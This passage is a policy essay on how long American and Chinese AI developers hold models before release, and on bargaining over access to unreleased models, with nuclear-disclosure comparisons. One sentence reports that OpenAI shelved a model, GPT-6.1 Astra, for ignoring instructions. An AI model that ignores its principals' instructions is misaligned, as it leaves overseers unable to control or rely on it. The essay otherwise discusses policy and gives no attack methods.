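A holding period of three months gives about 4 points, and six months gives 7 or 8. Epoch puts the average gap between the best open-weight and the best closed models since January 2026 at 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On these assumptions, a Chinese company that published the best open-weight model after holding it for six months might already have an unreleased model about as good as the best closed model available.

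The gap then widens until the next release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days later, on 4 November. The table applies that interval to three possible holding periods.

| Holding period | Hidden gap on release day | Hidden gap 100 days later, just before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | About 1 point | About 5 points |
| 3 months | About 4 points | About 8 points |
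| 6 months | 7 or 8 points | About 12 points |

The gap between two countries' unreleased models depends more on the difference between their holding periods than on the length of either. If American and Chinese developers both held their models for three months before release and improved at the same rate, the gap between their best internal models would be 8 points, the same as between their released models. If the Americans held theirs for six months and the Chinese for one, the American lead in internal models would be about 14 points.

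All of this depends on the rate of 15 points a year, but the conversion from months to points is uncertain. Epoch reports that open-weight models are 8 points, or four months, behind, which implies 24 points a year. This rate is higher partly because Epoch uses a lenient test of catching up, in which the open model only has to come out ahead in 5% of statistical samples. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* gives a lag of six months if the open model's central estimate must be higher, and that implies 16 points a year. At 24 points a year, a three-month holding period would hide 6 points instead of 4.

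The formula's weakest assumption is probably that progress is steady. If a developer finished a model a month ago that is 10 points better than its last one, the formula gives a hidden gap of about 1 point when the real gap is 10. American models made a jump of this kind in cyber ability in April 2026. The index also averages over many subjects, so a large hidden improvement in hacking might hardly move it. The formula can also overestimate the gap, because a developer that spends three months making a model safe may not have built anything better in the meantime.

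The method fails if a developer decides never to publish a model, because the holding period then has no end. A rival that keeps assuming three months will become more and more wrong.

### Gaps at American developers

OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, and has said it spent the time on safety research, risk assessment and further improvements. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have used later models in-house before releasing them: GPT-5.5 at OpenAI, and Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at Anthropic. The six-month figure comes from one important model and may not be typical.

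Anthropic's Mythos Preview is better evidence of a current gap. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has said that its staff used the model widely during the later stages of development and became four times as productive on average. The company also published detailed test results for the model, including a leap in cyber ability, while the public could not use it. CAISI later found it well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks. A Chinese agency can read these figures, but it has to rely on an American company and an American government body for them, and it can't repeat the tests.

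Gaps like this may also be largest when progress is fastest. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats release as a game in which a lab can give a new model to everyone at once, or to defenders first, which leaves attackers a generation behind. Early access for defenders was the lab's best choice in 80 to 95% of simulations, depending on the pair of models. The figure was 95% for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the largest jump in offensive ability. These percentages depend on how the game represents attackers and defenders, so they are not a forecast of what companies will do. But Anthropic did restrict Mythos Preview, and a lab that follows this logic will hold back the models that a rival most wants to see. An average holding period would then understate the gap for those models.

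OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for ignoring instructions and never released it, so outsiders can't tell how much better it is than the company's public flagship. It may be stronger at many tasks but too unreliable to sell. OpenAI could still use it internally, supervising it more closely than it could expect customers to.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. A rival can examine the manuscripts but not the model. If a proof is correct, the model was able to produce it, perhaps with human help, so the rival can raise its minimum estimate of OpenAI's capabilities. But it can't tell from the manuscripts how many failed attempts there were for each success, or whether the model is any good at cyberattacks.

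Researchers are divided on whether companies will hold back more in future. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. A company might keep such a model internal to avoid speeding up its competitors' research. As reasons why models might not stay internal, participants mentioned the pressure to earn money from them, leaks by insiders and the industry's habit of boasting. These are opinions from a small group, but they give a rival state reason to doubt that the gap between published and unreleased models will stay at its present size.

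### Evidence on Chinese developers

Much less is public about unreleased models in China. Alibaba and ByteDance keep their flagships closed, but outsiders can still query them. Alibaba's case confirms that published weights can understate what a Chinese company has. An agency that downloaded only Alibaba's open models would miss Qwen4-Max, and would earlier have missed Qwen 3 Max, which *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) lists among the closed models. By also testing the hosted flagship, the agency can raise its lower bound on Alibaba's capabilities.

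Outsiders can date only the end of the period in which Moonshot holds a model before publishing its weights. The company offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later; with K3.1 Pro it took twelve days. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which compares the timing of five weight releases, recommends recording four dates for each model: when the developer announces it, when it offers hosted access, when it publishes the weights, and when a given group of users can actually run it. Those dates would still not show when the developer first had a working model.

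DeepSeek's founder, Liang, has gone further than most in denying a gap between published and unreleased models. According to Wu's translation, he said that the model DeepSeek publishes is the same as the one it deploys, and that the company would not publish an inferior model while using a better one itself. If the transcript is genuine, this is useful evidence, but Liang may have meant only the model that DeepSeek serves to customers. According to the translation in The Low Down, he also told investors that DeepSeek builds models mainly to help its own researchers develop the next version faster. A company that works this way will probably use a new model internally for at least some time before publishing it.

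There seems to be no public figure, like the six months for GPT-4, for how long DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot has held any model internally. American developers are not very open either, but Charnock and colleagues describe a Californian law, SB 53, that requires them to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that companies might avoid such duties by describing internal use as research. The summaries also cover only developers subject to Californian law, and Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 doesn't specify what companies must disclose about their internal models.

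Without such evidence, a foreign government can easily guess wrong. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 surprised many people in Washington who had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to reach the level of Mythos Preview. Some of that surprise was excessive, since UK AISI and CAISI found K3 well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. But Moonshot must have had a working K3 for some time before July, and the people who were surprised had evidently not allowed for that.

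### China's compute deficit as an upper bound

The best public evidence for an upper limit on how capable Chinese models could be is China's shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that Liang told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's compute, which put it two years behind. According to figures they cite, the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, and their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion, about a ninth as much. That gap is smaller than the one Liang described, but still large.

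Liang's two-year figure is unreliable. In Wu's translation, he gives the gap as 6 to 12 months, 12 to 18 months and two years in a single remark. It is also unclear whether his figure of one-twentieth of American compute refers to China or to DeepSeek. EFE's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha*, relying on a Chinese business outlet's account of the meeting, reports a gap of 12 to 18 months and applies both that and the compute figure to DeepSeek. Elsewhere in the transcript, Liang uses "two years" for the gap in chips. All but the shortest of these estimates exceed the four to eight months that CAISI and UK AISI found for released models. Liang may have been measuring something else, so the difference is not necessarily due to unreleased American models.

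Another Chinese founder, Tang Jie of Z.ai, said at a conference in January 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. He had just taken his company public and had little commercial reason to play down Chinese progress, which makes the remark more credible. But he was making a general judgement and gave no figure for any unreleased model.

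Liang's numbers imply a rough ceiling on the size of model DeepSeek could have trained. OKdiario reports his estimate that training a model with 800 billion active weights, about eight times as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro has, would take around 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000, or 8% of the 200,000. DeepSeek also had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-series chips. If these figures are right, DeepSeek is unlikely to be hiding a model of that size.

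The upper limit is much higher for models of a more ordinary size. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H-series chips in almost 2.8 million chip-hours, not counting earlier research and experiments. Running 20,000 such chips for six months would provide about 88 million chip-hours, enough for 31 training runs like V3's or one 31 times as large. The true number would be lower because DeepSeek needs many of its chips for experiments and serving customers, but even a tenth of the total would be enough to train three more models like V3. A count of chips can't show whether the company trained such models or how good they are.

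Efficiency gains weaken the bound further. Liang's main boast to investors was that DeepSeek had come fairly close to the American companies with a twentieth of the compute. A rival that estimated DeepSeek's ability from its chips alone, using American companies as a guide, would have underestimated it.

The chip count may also be wrong. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that other Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If he meant chips that American export controls forbid, any count of legal sales would leave them out, and a ceiling based on that count would be too low.

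## How access already given changes a bargain

Suppose that in May 2026, a month after CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, China had offered the United States access to that model in exchange for access to GPT-5.5. The offer would have been worth almost nothing, however good the model was, because the United States already had access to it. An offer's value is the difference between what the receiver would have with the deal and what it would have without it.

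A side's no-deal outcome is what it would have without a deal. The idea is part of bargaining theory, which the mathematician John Nash first set out in *The Bargaining Problem* in 1950. A sensible negotiator turns down any agreement that is worse than the no-deal outcome, so a side that can do well without a deal can hold out for more. Nash assumed that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. But governments are often badly informed about what their rivals want, which matters when they have to judge whether a rival is bluffing.

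### Swapping secret models

Suppose a publishing state and a closed state each have one important model. Access to the closed state's model is worth 10 to the publishing state and harms the closed state by 6, perhaps because its rival learns how to copy or attack the model. Access to the publishing state's model is worth 8 to the closed state and harms the publishing state by 3. These numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

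If both models are secret, each side gets 0 without a deal. A swap gives the publishing state 10 − 3 = 7 and the closed state 8 − 6 = 2. Both are better off, so they should agree.

Now suppose that the publishing state's developers have already released their model. The closed state gets the benefit of 8 without a deal. A swap would leave it with 8 − 6 = 2, so it refuses. With other numbers, it would still refuse as long as giving access made it worse off, because it already has what it would get from the swap.

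The publishing state, by contrast, has already lost 3 by publishing and would now gain the full 10 from the swap, so it may well think the refusal is unfair.

A deal is still possible if the publishing state adds something else that the closed state wants. Nash's solution to the bargaining problem picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their no-deal outcomes, a formula that Ray and Vohra (2024) extend to bargaining in which coalitions can make threats. Let t be the value of the extra payment. With both models secret, the product is

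(7 − t)(2 + t),

which is largest when t is 2.5, and each side gains 4.5. Once the publishing state has released its model, the product becomes

(10 − t)(t − 6),

which is largest when t is 8, and each side gains 2. By publishing first, the publishing state has raised the price of access to its rival's model from 2.5 to 8.

The state whose model was published has lost a straight swap only if the closed state would otherwise have agreed to one. If giving access cost the closed state 9 instead of 6, it would refuse to swap without a payment even if both models were secret. American developers guard their training methods as trade secrets, so the real cost could be that high. Washington is also limited in what it can offer, because Beijing has no reason to pay for access to Muse Spark Open, which Meta has already given it.

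### Threatening to stop

The publishing state can't take back a released model, but it can threaten to withhold the next one unless it gets access in return. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's theory to cases where threats can play a role, as they can here. A threat works by making the other side's no-deal outcome worse. If the closed state believes it won't get the next model without a deal, its no-deal outcome for that model falls from 8 to 0, and a swap is again worth 2 to it.

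| Situation | Closed state's outcome without a deal | Its outcome with a swap | What it gains by agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models are secret | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The publishing state has released its model | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| The publishing state threatens to withhold its next model, and the closed state believes it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The publishing state makes the same threat, and the closed state does not believe it | 8 | 2 | −6 |

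Whether the closed state should believe the threat depends on what the publishing state gets from publishing. Suppose it gets 5, through foreign customers and influence over what other developers build on. If the talks failed, withholding the next model would avoid the loss of 3 but forgo the 5, leaving the publishing state 2 worse off than if it published. A closed state that knows these numbers will ignore the threat. If the publishing state got only 1 from publishing, withholding would leave it 2 better off, and the closed state would have good reason to believe the threat.

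Withholding a model from the United States is difficult partly because nobody can publish weights to everyone else and stop them from passing on a copy. To keep a model from CAISI, a Chinese developer would have to keep it from its foreign users too, and give up most of what it gains by publishing. It would lose much less by carrying out a threat that affected only one government, so such a threat would be easier to believe.

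In practice the closed state won't know exactly what its rival earns from publishing, so it has to guess. Let q be the probability that the publishing state would really withhold the model. By refusing a deal, the closed state can expect 8(1 − q), and by agreeing it gets 2. It should agree only if

8(1 − q) < 2,

which means that q must be above 75%. The threat can still help if the closed state is less sure than that. At 50%, the closed state expects 4 from refusing, so the publishing state has to add something worth 2 to the swap. Without the threat it would have to add 6.

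A publishing state might also carry out a threat at a loss so that it is believed next time. In the example, it loses 2 by withholding one model, but gains 10 if this persuades the closed state to accept a swap over the following model. Withholding is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-five chance of working, even if it works only once. But the closed state can make a similar calculation and hold out through one missed release to see whether a second follows.

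Washington would also have to work out what the missed release meant. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) describes tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour, each knowing that the other is doing the same. Moonshot released the weights of its last two main models 100 days apart, so Washington would notice fairly soon if the next set did not appear, but it could easily mistake the reason. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without weights in November, and a company may have purely commercial reasons to keep its best product to itself. For withholding to work as pressure, Beijing would have to tell Washington what it wanted.

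### Released models and future models

No government can recall released models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Access to them is worth nothing in a negotiation because everyone already has it. Beijing can bargain only with models not yet released, such as those Chinese developers will finish next year, by promising access or threatening to withhold it.

Models already released also weaken threats to withhold future ones. In the example, a closed state that lost the next model was left with nothing, but a real one would still have the older models. Successive models from one developer often have a lot in common, as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 do. Suppose the old model still gives the closed state 4 of the 8 it would get from the new one. Refusing a deal leaves it with 4, and agreeing leaves it with 8 − 6 = 2, so it should refuse even if it is certain the publishing state will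 carry out the threat.

Published models become less informative as they age. Once the old model is worth only 1, refusing leaves the closed state with 1 and agreeing leaves it with 2, so it should give in. If Beijing stopped publishing, Washington would therefore face little pressure in the first months and more later. Meanwhile, the publishing state would lose another 2 with each model it withheld. Beijing and the companies losing users abroad would need to be patient.

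A promise to keep publishing might be more useful than a threat to stop. The promise is worthless if the closed state expects the models to appear anyway. But if it sees only a 50% chance that the next one will, its expected value without a deal is 4, and a firm promise raises that to 8. The extra 4 doesn't justify giving up access if doing so loses it 6, but the closed state might agree to a more limited concession that loses it 2 or 3. American officials who doubt that the releases will continue, now that China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed its export rules, should be willing to concede a little more for an assurance that they will.

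### Whether publication is a concession

So far the example explains why a closed state would refuse. A Chinese negotiator could accept all of it and still argue that Washington owes something for what it has already received. That argument depends on counting the releases as a concession, meaning something one side gives up for the other's benefit.

A public act can still be aimed at a particular rival, so the objection that the developers gave the weights to everyone is weaker than it looks. When the United States declassified the size of its nuclear stockpile in 2010, an official told a reporter that Russia had not already received the figures and that they would now "be available to many parties". The official also said that Washington wanted more openness from China in particular, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear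 Stockpile* (2010). The Chinese releases included no statement of this kind. Moonshot's advance notice of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights was part of a product launch for users and developers.

Another objection is that companies, not the Chinese state, published the weights. States do bargain over what private companies do. For example, a government that cuts a tariff changes the terms on which foreign firms can sell, without owning any of the goods. Beijing could similarly promise to leave its developers free to publish. But that would be a concession about future models, and Beijing would have to make the promise to somebody. It made no such promise to Washington before DeepSeek or Moonshot released their current models.

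American critics of China can't easily raise this objection if they also accept the House committees' view that the releases are state strategy. But that view also implies that Beijing acted for its own advantage, which leads to the strongest objection.

If the Chinese side gains 5 from publishing and loses 3, it would have published anyway and has made no sacrifice that anyone should compensate. A Chinese commentator made much the same point against the United States in 2010, after Washington revised its nuclear strategy. *America's Struggles toward Nuclear Disarmament Can Not Be Blamed on China*, published in translation by Watching America, says that the United States should adjust its strategy in its own interest, and complains that some Americans saw the change as a huge contribution to the world and wanted something in return. An American negotiator could now use almost the same argument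 about China's published models.

Benefiting from a model's release doesn't by itself rule out demanding something in return, since a shopkeeper also profits from a sale and still expects the customer to pay. But unlike the customer, who accepted the price beforehand, Washington had not agreed to give anything in return when it downloaded V4 Pro.

If publishing models does a state more harm than good, its past releases were a real sacrifice and it can credibly threaten to stop. Otherwise, neither is true. Chinese officials who celebrate how widely the world has adopted Chinese models therefore weaken any later claim that the releases were a burden. The word "concession" would fit a future model that Beijing had the power and a reason to block, but allowed to be released because Washington had agreed to give something in return. It is a poor description of what Chinese developers have published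 so far.

### Openness as an invitation

There is a serious case for the opposite view, that a state can gain something in return by being open before anyone asks. The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed it during the Cold War. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he found some hope in the arms race itself. The great powers were used to responding to each other's moves, and he thought this habit could also produce arms reductions.

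He called his method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes the ground rules from his 1962 book. A state should take unilateral conciliatory steps and accept more risk only as its rival responds. It should publicly announce each step in advance, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and explicitly invite some form of response. It should keep taking steps for a considerable time even if the rival does not respond at first. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), by the arms control scholar Matthew Bunn, adds that each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed.

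In the best-known example, President Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that five days later the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The Soviets also stopped atmospheric tests while the two sides negotiated what became the Limited Test Ban Treaty. By autumn the exchange was slowing, partly because the Soviets had begun to make offers of their own and Washington did not want to keep answering them.

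It is unclear how closely anyone followed Osgood's plan. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said many years later that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. The episode does show that a rival can respond to a step it never bargained for. Bunn's explanation is that both countries wanted to avoid nuclear war and limit the cost of the arms race, but mistrust had kept them from acting on those goals.

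China's open releases only partly follow Osgood's rules. As he advised, they have continued even though the United States has not reciprocated. But publishing the full weights of a leading model is neither small nor reversible, and the developers did not present it as a step towards reducing tension or invite the United States to respond. Osgood thought the invitation was essential because a rival can otherwise attribute a friendly act to another motive, and these releases have an obvious commercial one.

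In *Reciprocity in international relations*, the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguishes specific from diffuse reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of things of equivalent value between specified partners, such as a swap of access to two named models. In diffuse reciprocity, each member of a group behaves well towards the others and expects to benefit over time, without matching each favour to a particular return.

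Open-weight releases are much closer to diffuse reciprocity than to specific reciprocity. On that view, China may already be getting some return from the open models of Meta and OpenAI. Those companies probably published for their own commercial reasons, but so did Moonshot. Diffuse reciprocity doesn't support demanding something specific from Washington in return for a particular model. A state that wants a specific return has to agree on it beforehand or take a risk. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* says that whoever moves first in an exchange "risks being exploited" and has to trust the other side.

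The numerical example leaves out this kind of long-term benefit because it counts only what each side gets from one deal. Suppose the closed state thinks that giving access now would improve its rival's later behaviour, for instance by making it more forthcoming after an accident. If the closed state values that improvement at more than 6, it should give access even though it already has the published model. That is a lot to expect from goodwill between rivals, but if the closed state can offer a lesser form of access and lose only 1, an expected benefit of just over 1 is enough. This supports Osgood's advice to start small, and it suggests that a publishing state should first ask for something its rival would lose little by giving.

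### The American stockpile disclosure of 2010

The 2010 stockpile disclosure is a closer comparison than the test halt, because the United States revealed a secret and hoped its rivals would do the same. *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, which the U.S. government released on 3 May 2010, put the stockpile at 5,113 warheads at the end of September 2009, down 84% from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The government also published how many warheads it had dismantled each year since 1994, but not how many American weapons were in Europe or how many of the 5,113 were active.

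At the Pentagon briefing, the defence official called the disclosure "a model" that "we hope that others will follow". He said the United States had very little visibility into China's nuclear programmes and wanted to exchange data with China. The disclosure was a public step that clearly invited others to follow, much as Osgood had recommended. In *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, Hans Kristensen expected it to put significant pressure on the other nuclear powers to reciprocate.

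Britain responded within a month. On 26 May the foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that the British stockpile would not exceed 225 warheads. Britain had previously given only the number available for operations, up to 160. Kristensen's *Britain Discloses Size of Nuclear Stockpile* describes the disclosure as following the French and American examples. But Britain was an ally, so Washington had less need of the information. In the UK Government's *UK Minister attends Review Conference following UK disclosure of nuclear stockpile* (2010), Hague says that openness would build trust between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. That had little to do with repaying the Americans, so any reciprocity was diffuse.

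China gave no number. The day after the American announcement, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said China exercised "extreme restraint" in developing nuclear weapons and would keep its forces at the lowest level its security required, according to AFP's *China pledges restraint in developing nuclear weapons* (2010). Iran's foreign ministry called the American arsenal unjustified and demanded an independent investigation to verify the figure.

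Chinese commentators argued that China should not follow the American example. Teng (2010), in *Transparency Conceals Fear*, argued that states with few nuclear weapons keep the details vague so that their forces remain an effective deterrent. An attacker that doesn't know how many warheads exist can't be confident of destroying them all. He also thought the American and Chinese arsenals were too unequal for a useful negotiation. Wang (2010), in *Should China Follow America's Example?*, suggested that the United States could be open because it was already so strong, and that China could wait until it was equally strong. He also wasn't sure the American figure was true.

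About ten years later the official position was similar. Lo reports in *American hostility means China can't come clean on its nuclear arsenal* that the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department said China maintained "a certain degree of ambiguity" about its warhead numbers and would join arms limitation talks only if the United States committed to cutting its arsenal to about China's level. Outsiders still have to estimate the size of China's arsenal. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) put it at around 620 warheads and expect it to keep growing, although Teng had predicted that China would not build up its stockpile.

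Britain also changed course in 2021, when it raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads and said it would stop publishing its numbers of weapons and deployed warheads. *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says that Britain had in effect given up its ability to criticise Chinese or Russian secrecy. Here too, the information already disclosed stayed public, but the ceiling that Hague announced in 2010 is becoming a poorer guide to Britain's current arsenal.

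This looks like a poor result for anyone who hopes that being open first will lead a rival to reciprocate. Washington made an explicit request, and the rival it most wanted to persuade did not reciprocate. Kennedy had done better in 1963, but he asked the Soviets to stop something that both sides could resume at any time, while the 2010 request was for information that could not be taken back once shared.

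The refusal doesn't prove that Washington lost leverage by disclosing the number. As the example would predict, China had the figure and no longer needed to offer anything for it. But Beijing might also have refused a negotiated exchange if it valued ambiguity as highly as Teng said. Beijing also learned little from the disclosure, because Kristensen had published an estimate in February 2009 that turned out to be only 87 warheads off. It would probably have offered little for the figure.

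### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Most importantly, publishing a model's weights gives a rival far more than America's 2010 disclosure of its nuclear stockpile did. Washington kept its weapons and published only how many it had, 5,113, which nobody could use to build a warhead. A state that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can study it, run it and use it for its own purposes. The publisher therefore loses more leverage than Washington did, if a swap was ever possible. China also has a stronger case for some return than America had in 2010, at least morally.

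China's releases are also easier to check than the American warhead figure. Wang could reasonably question that figure because an outsider had no way to count the warheads, whereas CAISI could test V4 Pro itself. A rival that doubts whether an open gesture is genuine has an excuse not to answer it. Washington can't use that excuse for the published models, but it can for what Chinese developers keep back.

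Teng and Wang defended secrecy for the side with the smaller arsenal, which needed it to survive. In AI, the leading companies keep their best models closed, while those that trail publish their best models or something close to them. American officials therefore can't argue that secrecy protects the weaker side. They can argue that American models would do more harm in a rival's hands, that the models belong to companies, or that the United States already has what China is offering.

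Wang advised China to stay secret until it was strong enough to be open. Chinese AI developers may do the reverse. A company that is behind has little to lose by showing rivals its work and a lot to gain from users who would otherwise choose an American model. If it caught up, publishing would cost more because it would be giving away a lead. If publishing cost 7 instead of 3 and still earned 5, the company would be better off keeping the model closed. A threat to stop publishing would then be believable, and the next model would be worth more to Washington than any that Chinese companies have published so far.

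## What each side can demand for unreleased models

US and Chinese leaders both endorsed reciprocity in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he wanted to build the relationship with China on "balance and reciprocity" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping, China's president, told Donald Trump that they had given the relationship new meaning based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent and Xi were talking about relations in general. If their governments applied the principle to unreleased AI models, they would first have to agree on what makes an exchange equal, and there are at least four possible standards.

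| Standard | What each side would have to show | Who would gain more |
|---|---|---|
| Equal depth | A model at the same level of access, such as weights for weights | China |
| Equal recency | Its best current model | China, because the American model is probably better |
| Equal risk | Any model that passes an agreed danger threshold | Mostly China, because American models usually pass first |
| Equal share | The same fraction of its AI programme | Depends on what the two sides count |

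Most of these definitions of reciprocity favor China because the United States has more to disclose. An American negotiator who agreed to reciprocal model access without settling on a definition could end up having to disclose a great deal.

### Equal depth of access

American evaluators have white-box access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. A standard of equal depth would give Chinese evaluators white-box access to an American model that is currently closed.

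The depth of an evaluator's access determines which questions it can answer. CAISI could have removed GLM-5.2's refusals and measured what the model did without them, but a Chinese agency can't do that with GPT-5.5. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model, without the "blind trust" that closed models require.

Washington would reply that the same depth of access can do much more harm to one side than to the other. A state that held the weights of Mythos Preview could use the model to search American software for flaws. The weights of a model several months behind would be much less useful to a rival. Requiring equal depth also does not specify which model each side must show, so China could meet the standard with GLM-5.2 and reveal nothing about what Z.ai is building now.

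### Each side's best current model

Equal recency deals with that problem, but the result depends on what "current" means. If it means the best model offered to the public, China has nearly complied already, since anyone can download its highest-scoring one. The United States would have to provide access to Claude Fable 5.2. Chinese researchers already have some black-box access to American models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that many use them through overseas proxies, which the American companies forbid but Chinese authorities tolerate, despite having approved none of the models.

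If "current" means the best model that a developer has, including unreleased ones, China's past releases don't count and both sides have to disclose information about their best models. An American negotiator should prefer to argue for this definition, because GLM-5.2's weights did not reveal how good GLM-5.3 would be. But the United States might regret winning that argument, because China would learn about the leading model while the United States would learn about one that was probably several months behind.

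Washington would get some reassurance in return. Kimi K3 surprised many people there in July, and they could have known what to expect months earlier if they had seen Moonshot's internal models. But the reassurance would be incomplete because neither side could easily prove that the model it showed was its best.

The two sides could agree to show each other their best models from six months earlier. CAISI's general estimates put Chinese models six to eight months behind American ones, so the Americans would show a model roughly as capable as China's newest releases. That would protect the American lead quite well. But Washington would receive a six-month-old Chinese model that it could probably already have downloaded, and neither side would find out what the other was working on now.

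### Models that pass a danger threshold

Under equal risk, each side would give access only to models that exceeded an agreed capability threshold, for instance in hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Of the four standards, this one has the clearest reason, since a state has more need to understand a rival's model if that model could seriously harm it. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that China promotes open AI to the world but privately fears Mythos, a closed American model.

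If the two governments set the threshold at 40% on ExploitBench, the public test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the United States would have to give access to two models and China to none. On CAISI's figures, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, though a second run might put GPT-5.5 below the threshold. Of the Chinese models, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, and Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint British and American test. A 20% threshold would also cover both Chinese models, but the United States can already download them.

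Special access to dangerous Chinese models would be useful to Washington only before publication. Once the weights are public, anyone can get them, including American agencies and criminals. With GLM-5.3, an American agency would have learned most by taking part in Z.ai's security reviews before release. MacCarthy proposes a related system in which authorised auditors would test every model, including open Chinese ones, for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before release. Sites such as Hugging Face could host foreign open models only if they passed. The United States could set up this hosting rule without China's agreement, but it would not let American officials see models that Chinese companies never meant to publish.

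The problem with equal risk is that a state has the most reason to hide the models its rival has the most reason to see. A Chinese agency with enough access to check whether Mythos Preview can build attacks could also use it to build them. The two sides could reduce this problem by exchanging test results and descriptions of safeguards without giving access to the model. They might also start with biological and nuclear risks, where both want to keep dangerous knowledge from third parties. Since April 2024, a US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China's AI safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among the risks it covers.

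The United States and China would still have to agree on the threshold. The United States has a cyber benchmark for deciding which models need government review, but it classified the benchmark because a published threshold could reveal what its own hackers can do. China would be very unlikely to accept a rule whose terms it could not read. Because American models reach most cyber skills about four months before Chinese models, the United States would usually have to disclose first and hope that China did the same once its models caught up.

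### The same share of each programme

Equal share would require both sides to publish the weights of the same fraction of all their models, including unreleased ones. Suppose American developers have 40 large models, of which 8 have published weights, 17 are closed but available to the public, and 15 are unreleased. Chinese developers have 20, of which 12 have published weights, 3 are closed but available to the public, and 5 are unreleased. China would then have opened 60% of its models and the United States 20%, so American developers would have to open 16 more to match China. These numbers are invented, but China's real share is probably also higher.

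If the two governments counted only unreleased models, China's advantage would disappear, because neither side has opened any. If each opened 20% of them, the United States would show three models and China one. Washington could complain that it was showing three times as many, and Beijing could answer that the United States would still be hiding 12 models to China's four.

If each side had to show a fraction of its unreleased models, a state couldn't comply by showing one harmless model. But nobody can calculate a fraction without knowing the total, which is part of what each side wants to hide. A developer could also inflate the count with dozens of small variants, then show those and withhold the important models.

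Measuring shares of computing power would make that harder. But American companies spend so much more on AI that a tenth of their computing power would be far larger than a tenth of China's.

### The best case for each side

China's best case is that both countries are safer when neither has to guess what the other can do, and that at present only China has to guess about the other's released models. It can make this case without calling its own releases a concession.

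Beijing can also point out that Anthropic has shut China out of even the defensive uses of Mythos Preview. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Project Glasswing, the company's programme for sharing the model, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July 2026 but included no Chinese institution.

These arguments have limits. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* found few Chinese observers who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model, so Chinese experts may feel they have a fair idea of what it can do, although believing the claims is no substitute for testing them. China also gets some of the defensive benefit. Mythos found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, an open-source media library, and Chinese users can install the repaired version. But such patches don't protect software that only Chinese organisations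 use.

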